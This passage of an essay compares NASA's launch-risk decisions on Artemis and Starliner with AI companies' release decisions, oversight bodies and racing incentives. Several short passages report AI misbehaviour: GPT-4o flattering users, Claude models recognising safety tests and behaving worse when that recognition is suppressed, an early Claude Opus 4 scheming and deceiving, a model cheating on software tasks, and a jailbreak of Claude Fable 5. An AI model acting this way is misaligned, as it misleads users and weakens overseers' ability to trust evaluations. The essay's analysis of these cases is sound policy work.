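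Unanimity can mean that engineers have settled their doubts, or that people with doubts have left or stopped speaking. Wayne Hale, the former shuttle manager, recalled that a good shuttle review could include "sometimes acrimonious debate". By March 2026, NASA had been arguing about the shield for three years, so a quiet meeting is not surprising. But it is weak evidence against Camarda's claim that employees were afraid to contradict the programme.

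The managers also declined to estimate the chance of losing the crew. Before Artemis I, NASA had put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125. Honeycutt, the mission manager, now doubted that such figures meant much. He said the chance of the mission not going to plan was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. In Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt*, he explained that about half of all new rockets had historically succeeded. His remarks were about the whole mission and the rocket, so they don't estimate the danger from the heat shield.

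His caution about numbers is understandable, because the shuttle's early risk estimates were far too optimistic and the new rocket had flown only once. Without a figure, though, outsiders can't compare the risk that managers accepted with a limit fixed in advance. NASA does set such limits. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives a threshold of 1 in 30 for losing the crew on each of the first two Moon landing missions. Pope's range for the heat shield alone runs from well below that threshold to well above it.

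### How much one safe return can prove

Orion splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Like the shuttle's first safe return, this was weak evidence about the risk.

Suppose that before the flight there were two equally likely possibilities: a 1 in 10 chance that the shield would fail, or a 1 in 100 chance. A safe return has a probability of 0.90 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the worse case after one safe return is

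0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476.

Belief in the worse figure therefore falls only from 50% to about 48%. More flights would lower it slowly:

| Safe flights in a row | Probability that the risk is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 31 | 5% |

The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident. Even that record would leave a 9% chance that the higher risk estimate was correct. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but the danger from the O-rings rose sharply in cold weather. A failure would have been much more informative than a success, since one loss would have raised the probability of the higher risk estimate from 50% to 91%.

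The flight does just as little to rule out Pope's estimate. If risks of 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 were equally likely before launch, a safe return would leave a 45% chance that the risk was 1 in 5.

Inspecting a returned shield can reveal more, because it may be intact, slightly cracked or close to failure. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the Artemis II shield performed as expected. NASA's side-by-side photographs show irregular wear on the Artemis I shield and a much more even surface on the Artemis II shield.

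Camarda had predicted that the new path would do little to prevent the damage, so the shield's condition tested his claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a much cleaner shield was 20% if he was right and 90% if NASA was right. If the two views were equally likely beforehand, seeing the cleaner shield would lower the probability of Camarda's view from 50% to about 18%, whereas the safe landing alone barely changed it.

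The result supports NASA's explanation of the damage and its choice of path, although the analysis is NASA's own and covers only one shield on one path. The decision looks more like a justified revision than like the O-ring waivers, because engineers had found a cause, tested it and predicted that a changed path would help. But cost and schedule also influenced the choice of remedy, and the outside reviewers depended on NASA's data.

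The flight cannot show that NASA handled dissent well. Camarda had expected the crew to return safely. He was more afraid that success would convince NASA's leaders that they made decisions well. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this worry, telling Wattles that after getting lucky, "we convince ourselves we're better than we really are".

The next heat shield will show whether NASA has avoided that mistake. Artemis III will carry the more permeable version but stay in Earth orbit. A capsule returning from the Moon travels about 40% faster than one returning from the space station, so each kilogram has about twice as much energy to lose. Unless NASA adds another test, the new shield will probably first return from the Moon on Artemis IV, with astronauts aboard who have just landed there.

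### Doubtful test results at AI companies

OpenAI faced a similar question about the burden of proof in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version scored well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April.

Users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published on 2 May, the company said that training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery, because people often like answers that agree with them.

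Staff had discussed the danger of flattery before, but the release process included no specific test for it. Like the Thiokol engineers, the testers correctly suspected a problem but could not quantify it, and the available data supported a launch. OpenAI admitted that releasing the update had been the wrong decision and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

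The public account doesn't mention a deadline, so the case is better evidence of how OpenAI weighed doubts than of schedule pressure. It is also not a clear case of normalisation of deviance. Five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 may have made another one feel routine, but nobody has shown that OpenAI saw the same fault each time and learned to accept it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. The company had to decide whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only ordinary internet access scored 25%.

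The result did not prove that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because a good written plan is far from a working weapon and few people took part. Anthropic had shown that earlier models were safely below the threshold, but it could not show this for the new one. It therefore applied its stricter safeguards, including tighter protection against theft of the model and filters that check conversations in real time for dangerous weapons information.

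The day before the Challenger launch, uncertainty about the O-rings counted in favour of flying, whereas Anthropic responded to uncertainty about its model by adding protection. The filters could inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but a missed danger could have done far more harm.

Anthropic could be cautious without giving up its release because it could add filters to a finished model, while NASA could not easily replace a shield that it had already attached. Anthropic's caution is therefore less impressive than a long delay would have been. Although Anthropic was strict about whether the safeguards should apply, it relaxed what one of them had to achieve by narrowing its rule on theft by insiders shortly before the release.

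A fault that returns from one model to the next would be a closer match for the O-rings. The best candidate so far is models' tendency to recognise safety tests, which makes a good test result weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic described this behaviour in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It was a problem again with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released without a formal assessment from Apollo Research.

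Anthropic investigated the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, to see whether it would then behave worse. In some cases it did. This resembles the work on the heat shield more than the early response to the O-rings, because the researchers looked for the mechanism and ran an experiment that could have produced an unfavourable result.

But neither system card sets a limit on how often a model may recognise tests before the test results are treated as invalid. NASA had a written requirement for the O-rings, so investigators could later find the waivers. If AI companies gradually accept more test recognition with each release, no waivers will record the change. Setting a limit now, before the next model exceeds it, would make any later loosening visible.

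## Who has the power to say no

Paul Hill's review team and Charles Camarda reached opposite conclusions about Orion's heat shield, but neither had the authority to decide whether Artemis II flew. They could only advise, and managers can ignore advice. Someone with the power to block can hold up a launch or a release by refusing to agree to it. A criterion is less likely to be dropped to meet a deadline if someone with that power is not also responsible for the schedule.

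### Who can stop a launch

The launch director can stop a countdown, and the mission management team can withhold approval in the days before launch. Both work for the organisation that wants to launch. Since the loss of Columbia, NASA has also relied on technical authority, a system in which senior engineers, safety officers and doctors oversee a programme's technical decisions without reporting to the programme's manager.

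A manager who wants a waiver from a technical requirement needs the agreement of the authority responsible for that requirement. When there is a risk to people, NASA's rules also require the technical authorities to agree, the safety organisation to agree that the risk is acceptable, and the manager to formally accept it. The people who will take the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must consent too, which gives astronauts a formal say in whether they fly.

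If a manager and a technical authority disagree, they can take the dispute up their separate chains of command, which meet at the NASA administrator. The administrator can overrule the technical authority's objection, and also answers to the White House for the launch date.

The Space Force can refuse a launch that endangers the public, for example if the rocket's self-destruct system lacks a valid certification. It does not judge whether the crew is safe.

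The other outside bodies mostly advise. In its report for 2024, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025) noted that its members do not normally do detailed technical analysis. NASA's inspector general can demand records and publish findings, but cannot ground a rocket. Congress could ground one by passing a law or withholding money, though it rarely deals with a single launch. Lately it has directed NASA to fly more often, according to Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee (*NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program*, 2026).

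| Who | Power before a launch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Launch director and mission management team | Block | They work for the organisation that owns the date |
| Technical authorities | Block, subject to appeal | The administrator can overrule them |
| Astronauts | Withhold consent | Covers only the risk to the crew |
| Space Force | Block | Covers only danger to the public |
| Safety panel | Advise | NASA can decline the advice |
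| Inspector general | Advise and demand records | NASA can reject the recommendations |
| Congress | Change the law or the budget | Slow, and seldom about one launch |

### The warning about Artemis III

At the start of 2026, NASA planned to go straight from Artemis II to a landing near the Moon's south pole on Artemis III. The safety panel's report for 2025, published on 25 February, concluded that this mission could not go ahead "with appropriate margins of safety", as quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

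The panel objected mainly to a "stacking of firsts", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. The crew would have been the first to use SpaceX's Starship lander, the first to wear new spacesuits on the Moon and the first to land near its south pole. The lander also needed refuelling in space, which nobody had done on that scale. A fault in any of these could have endangered the crew, and engineers would have had no earlier flight to learn from.

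Starship had made 11 test flights by then without reaching orbit. The lander is about 171 feet (52 metres) tall and 29.5 feet (9 metres) wide, and the panel doubted that a vehicle so tall and narrow could land safely on uneven, badly lit ground. The panel asked NASA to spread the new steps over several missions and warned against letting schedule pressure override work to reduce risk.

The panel also set out four principles for technical authority, listed in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Technical authorities should be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply the same standards to every programme, have enough resources, and have lasting support from NASA's leaders. Engineers with the right to object still need time to study the design, and the need for resources was pressing because so many people had left in 2025.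 SpaceQ reported that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960.

On 27 February, two days after the report came out, Isaacman announced that Artemis III would become the docking test in Earth orbit and that the first landing would move to Artemis IV.

### Why NASA changed the mission

The report probably didn't cause the change, despite the timing, because two days was far too short to redesign a mission. Isaacman said NASA had been discussing the plan with industry for several weeks. "I can't say we actually collaborated on it," he said of the panel, according to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*. He called its points "pretty obvious observations".

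However, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*, the panel had made the recommendation public before its report came out, on 19 December 2025, the day after Isaacman took office. It had also raised the issue in its 2023 report. Isaacman said he had recently told panel members that he agreed with every point. He therefore knew the panel's position before he announced the new plan, and its advice could have influenced him.

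NASA had other reasons to change the mission. Starship was well behind schedule, and docking in Earth orbit would not require refuelling. Launch teams were losing practice during three-year gaps between flights. Officials said the idea had circulated inside NASA for some time, but that they could act on it only after Congress provided more money and President Trump issued an executive order on space in December.

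NASA did much of what the panel advised, but no public evidence shows that it did so because of the panel's advice. Panel members had worried about the mission for years before NASA changed it, so their advice alone was probably not enough. Memos or early drafts of the new plan, especially any from before 19 December, could show how much the advice mattered.

The redesign also kept NASA's target of landing in early 2028, which had been in place since mid-2025. This made the advice easier to accept than a recommendation to postpone. But with the docking test planned for mid-2027, engineers would have well under a year to fix any fault it revealed.

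### A new warning about Artemis IV

On 22 October 2026, the panel praised the new Artemis III and said it would soon formally recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV. Several of the untested steps had moved to that mission along with the landing. The plans for trying them out beforehand appear in Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) and in NASA's announcements:

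| New step | Planned trial before astronauts depend on it |
|---|---|
| Docking Orion with a lander | Artemis III, in Earth orbit, 2027 |
| Moving supercold propellant between spacecraft | SpaceX demonstration, early 2027 |
| Landing on the Moon | One SpaceX landing without a crew, late 2027 |
| Restarting the lander's engine on the Moon | The same SpaceX flight |
| Lifting off and returning to lunar orbit | NASA does not require one |

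The missing test, of whether the lander can climb to orbit and meet Orion, matters most for a crew's survival. Astronauts may be able to turn back if they cannot land, but they have no other way home if the lander cannot lift off. An engine restart tests only part of the ascent.

Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said members had heard that refuelling one lander would take 22 launches. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it would take six to eight. The difference matters because supercold propellant slowly boils away while it waits in orbit. If, for illustration, SpaceX had 60 days to deliver it all, 22 launches would mean one every 2.7 days, while seven would mean one every 8.6 days. SpaceX had not yet transferred such propellant between spacecraft in orbit, so neither estimate had been tested in flight.

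The panel cannot make NASA add an ascent test. The day after the panel's warning, Isaacman said in prepared remarks published by Cowing that NASA would not let "layers of process, bureaucratic inertia, and endless deliberation" take precedence over building and flying hardware. He was describing a general approach and may not have had the panel in mind. But he also wanted a landing before Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own astronauts. Adding the test could make NASA miss the 2028 date, so NASA's response will be better evidence of the panel's influence than the redesign of Artemis III was.

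### How the checks failed on Starliner

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which is not part of Artemis, is a much better documented case of schedule pressure. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched to the International Space Station on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and they temporarily lost full control of the capsule. They docked after recovering four of the five.

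NASA had some warning of these failures. Tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, the highest temperatures at which engineers had shown they worked. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which summarises the 312-page investigation report.

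Investigators interviewed 66 people and connected some of the bad decisions to the schedule. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch. In a summary quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman attributed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" to more than 30 scheduled launch attempts. People who are always a few months from launch have little time for a problem that needs a year of work.

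NASA also wanted two companies that could carry its astronauts, so that one could take over if the other had to stop flying. That is a sensible safety goal for the station, but it gave managers a reason to keep Starliner going. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA admitted in a statement that the goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

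Judged by the four questions, the thruster decision looks like erosion. The limits existed in advance, and NASA accepted the risk without evidence that the hazard had shrunk. The published accounts do not make clear how the technical authorities handled the risk. Part of the problem was that NASA's engineers did not know the capsule well enough to challenge Boeing, because NASA had bought Starliner's flights as a service and left much of the engineering oversight to the company.

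After Starliner docked, managers had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it. Some people felt that NASA was being made to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Interviewees described yelling, and one compared opposing the dominant view to "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that people berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

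NASA finally refused to fly the astronauts home on Starliner. It sent the capsule back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March. Another thruster failed during Starliner's return, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone on board. The checks therefore failed before launch, and they worked only late and badly before the return.

They failed again afterwards. NASA requires an independent investigation of any Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes accidents costing more than $2 million. Starliner's costs were about 100 times that, but NASA did not declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. At first, the programme investigated itself. NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 and declared the mishap a year later, under an administrator who had not made the original decisions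 and had less reason to defend them.

The safety panel did not see the full extent of the problem at first. According to *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* (Tribou, 2025), its report for 2024 commended NASA's handling of the mission. The same report called open reprisals against people who raised safety concerns exceedingly unlikely. That may have been true, but people can also silence a colleague by shouting or by not listening. A year later, the panel criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap and asked it to make such declarations mandatory.

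NASA has since set firmer conditions for Starliner. Isaacman said no crew will fly until engineers have corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system, and he refused to keep setting launch dates that the programme could not meet. As of June 2026, the next flight, which will not carry a crew, could still be a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). But the panel remains worried about the Moon landers because NASA is buying them under similar fixed-price contracts.

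### Who can stop a release from inside

At AI companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough usually also run the business. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has a clearer power to block a release, and it can also require safeguards. OpenAI confirmed this power in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, who was reviewing the company's restructuring. The agreement lets the committee stop a model's release even if OpenAI's other rules would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so it is somewhat removed from sales targets. But it depends on staff to report their findings, and it is not publicly known to have overruled management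 on a release.

Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A director considering a veto today would remember this, even though the dispute was not about a particular release.

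At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to elect directors. This could change who runs the company over months or years, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release planned within days. The Trust has more direct power over releases justified by competitors' conduct.

No leading AI company has published an arrangement quite like NASA's technical authority, in which a named engineer outside the product team must approve any change to a requirement. A company could create a similar role without a new law, but it would have to protect the engineer's job and budget and publish any decision by the chief executive to overrule the engineer's objections.

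### What outsiders can compel before a release

Independent testers have no power to block a release. They can publish criticism if their contract allows it, or advise the company privately. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version after further training. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, but this finding did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the model.

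Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models through voluntary agreements. They may have access to secret information about weapons or hacking that private testers lack, but they cannot demand a model or delay its release. According to an estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, CAISI has a budget of $15 million and would need $84 million a year to do the work that Trump's AI plan gives it.

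The European Union's AI Act goes further. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations, so the notice is often due before release. The company must also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases.

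The company can release the model without the Commission's permission. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information, test the model, order safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The state cannot reject the report, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, which gives some force to criteria that used to be voluntary.

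Fining companies for breaking their own criteria gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company that earned $10 million a day from a new model would make that much in 2.4 hours.

California also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Like NASA's dissent process, these rules help a worried engineer reach someone senior, but they do not delay the release while that person considers the warning.

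New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, which was the closest either state had come to a legal limit on launches.

| Who | What it can compel before a release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | More safeguards, or a halt |
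| Outside testers | Nothing |
| UK and US government institutes | Nothing; access is voluntary |
| European Union | Notification, testing and risk reduction, but no prior approval |
| California | A published framework and a report by release day |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar publication, but no prior approval |

### The US government steps in

The most dramatic interruption of 2026 came from outside these bodies. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public while continuing to supply trusted organisations with Mythos, a version of the model without the same safeguards. Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that let Fable search for security flaws in software.

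On 12 June, the US government banned non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not separate citizens from everyone else, so it suspended access for all users. The company called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued it gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

Anthropic worked with officials on a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

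While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied on 26 June by giving the model only to a small group of trusted partners, but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. After negotiations with officials, OpenAI announced a general release in July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

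Trump also signed an executive order in June on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a framework, due by 1 August, for voluntary review of powerful models before release. The administration describes the order's provisions as voluntary, but a company that had just seen the government shut off a rival's product might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a review.

The government showed that it could block a model with export controls rather than an AI safety law. But it acted against Fable three days after the release, and no published limit defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify restrictions. Without such a limit, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a dangerous release or overreacted to an ordinary flaw. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a framework for judging severity might have avoided the restrictions. The Space Force's refusal to accept an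 expired self-destruct certification is easier to defend because everyone knows the expiry date beforehand.

### Did politics slow releases or speed them up?

In these two cases, political pressure slowed access to the models. It probably also sped up some safety work, since Anthropic built its new blocking system in less than three weeks while its product was offline. The company might have fixed the jailbreak anyway, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

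The same Trump administration had earlier scrapped President Biden's requirement that companies give the government their safety test results, including whether users could get round a model's safeguards. This was part of a policy of lighter regulation, and it left officials with less advance information about the kind of flaw that alarmed them in June.

Lutnick also presented the approval of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. An official with that aim has reasons both to stop a model that could help foreign hackers and to get it back on the market quickly. The government was therefore not a neutral judge of safety, though nothing in these episodes shows it pressing a company to skip a test.

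Politicians mostly press NASA to land on the Moon before January 2029. Their demands on AI companies can conflict, with officials calling for speed in a speech about China but demanding a delay after a phone call from Amazon. Sam Altman called OpenAI's negotiations "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion".

A voluntary framework could reduce the confusion by defining severity levels for jailbreaks, the tests that establish them and the response to each. It would work more like a launch limit if officials set those levels before seeing any company's model. But as long as the review is voluntary, a company can still release a model that fails it, and officials who want to stop the release will have to use export controls again.

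## What a delay costs and who pays for it

When the Space Launch System was delayed, taxpayers covered most of the cost and NASA kept the mission. No other organisation could have taken over within a few weeks and flown Orion around the Moon. An AI company that delays a model gives up its own income, and its customers can switch to a rival the same day. It may also lose investors and its influence over how the rest of the industry behaves.

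### Who paid for the rocket's delays

The rocket's budget in 2022 was about $2.6 billion, or $7 million a day. A day's delay wasted less than that, because some of the work was necessary anyway. Congress continued to fund the program through the delays, and the contractors kept working. The delays embarrassed NASA, but it lost no customers.

NASA has a rival in China, which Isaacman thinks could land astronauts within three years. A six-week slip uses up about 4% of that time. AI companies compete on a much shorter timescale. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a company leads by three months, six weeks is almost half of its lead.

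If China landed first, the United States would lose prestige and perhaps some say over what happens on the Moon, but NASA could still fly its own mission. A Chinese landing also would not change the danger to an American crew, so NASA cannot argue that the harm will happen anyway. The race would matter more if China were only months from landing.

### How much AI companies lose by waiting

Customers switched quickly in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had held more than half of usage from January to June on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* (潘, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share fell to about 35% in the first week of September, while OpenAI's rose to about 65%. Those figures add up to 100%, so they probably leave out other companies. OpenRouter's users can also switch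 unusually easily.

Some investors told Reuters they were reassessing Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses, according to IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. A week earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. The company was still assessing the new model's safety, and these accounts don't show that it planned to relax a safeguard.

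Other delays seem to have done less harm. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Anthropic kept more than half of OpenRouter's usage during those months. It probably lost few customers because no rival was offering anything much better.

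In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in late October, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share prospectus as saying that it would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The rise in its shares that morning is weak evidence that waiting costs little. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend, and these may also have affected the price.

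A company therefore seems to lose little by delaying a release while it is ahead, and much more once a rival has a better model ready. This means it can lose the most from caution when competition is closest.

### When another day is worth the cost

A simple rule shows how these costs affect a release. Let h be the harm that one more day of safety work would avert, and s the share of that harm the company would bear itself, for example through lawsuits. Let r be the part of the harm that would happen anyway through a rival's model, and c the company's daily cost of waiting. A company that considers only its own finances waits another day if

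s × h × (1 − r) > c.

Suppose h is $50 million, s is 0.1, r is 0 and c is $10 million. Waiting another day would save the company $5 million and cost it $10 million, so it releases the model. Society would gain from the delay, because it would avoid $50 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. The company has calculated its own interest correctly, since other people would suffer the remaining $45 million of harm.

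If r is 0.9 instead, waiting another day averts only $5 million of harm, even counting everyone's losses, so the delay isn't worth it for society either.

| s | r | Harm averted for the company | Harm averted for everyone | Company's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | $5 million | $50 million | Release | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0 | $15 million | $50 million | Wait | Wait |
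| 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.5 million | $5 million | Release | Release |
| 1 | 0.9 | $5 million | $5 million | Release | Release |

A daily cost of $10 million is plausible for a large company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so $10 million is a little over 5% of its daily revenue.

The last two rows of the table show the reasoning companies' safety frameworks use in their clauses about rivals. But a company can easily overestimate r. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. American rivals may have caught up sooner, but r was probably well below 0.9 for at least part of that time.

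The companies' choices also affect r. Two companies might each release a model because they expect the other to do so. If both waited, r would fall to 0, and society would avoid $50 million of harm a day at a cost of at most $20 million. Each company would also lose less by waiting, because its customers would have no better model to switch to. If c fell to $4 million, each would choose to wait even with s at 0.1.

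### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses the company's cost to estimate society's loss, but it is only a rough guide. When a customer moves to a rival, one company loses money that another gains. Society loses the benefit that people would have had from the delayed model. That benefit could be worth much less than $10 million a day, or much more if the model would have sped up medical research.

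The rule also lets a company discount all of its own losses by r. In practice, a court may hold a company responsible for what its model did even if a criminal could have used another model. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore wait when the rule implies it would release.

The value of h also changes from day to day. Testers usually find the easiest problems early, so ten more days of testing might justify the delay, while the next ten might not.

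For the worst disasters, s, the company's share of the harm, shrinks because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of harm, it would bear at most 5%. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

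The people who run a company may care about more than its finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Directors can therefore consider harm to outsiders, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Why companies race towards a shared danger

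*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why a company might not be careful even if s were 1 and it bore all the harm it caused. In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

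A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

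safety = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that a team with no skill could match the most skilled team by giving up all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
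| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and in these cases so does having more teams. The danger also rises when teams know how skilled they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut back on safety.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no release dates, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, it also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only developers who ignore safety bear the risk. Neither assumption fits the misuse of today's AI systems well, because most of the harm falls on people other than the developers.

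Armstrong and colleagues' result still matters for the waiting rule, because the teams in their model take risks even though they would suffer from the disaster themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, showing that when the winner gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second can cancel the deterrent effect of a catastrophe, however large.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more reason for hope. It models two companies that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good, where a disaster would end both companies' profits. If each can see at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, or trust each other too little, they may race until disaster.

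Armstrong and colleagues found that information about skill was dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies instead learn whether a rival has stopped, which usually helps. This supports Amodei's (2026) proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, since the evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

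Some AI company leaders seem willing to make such a promise. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

### How a race affects the release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies the choice of release date. In the paper, two companies improve their models over time with diminishing gains, and a better model does less harm. The company that releases first gets more than half of the market.

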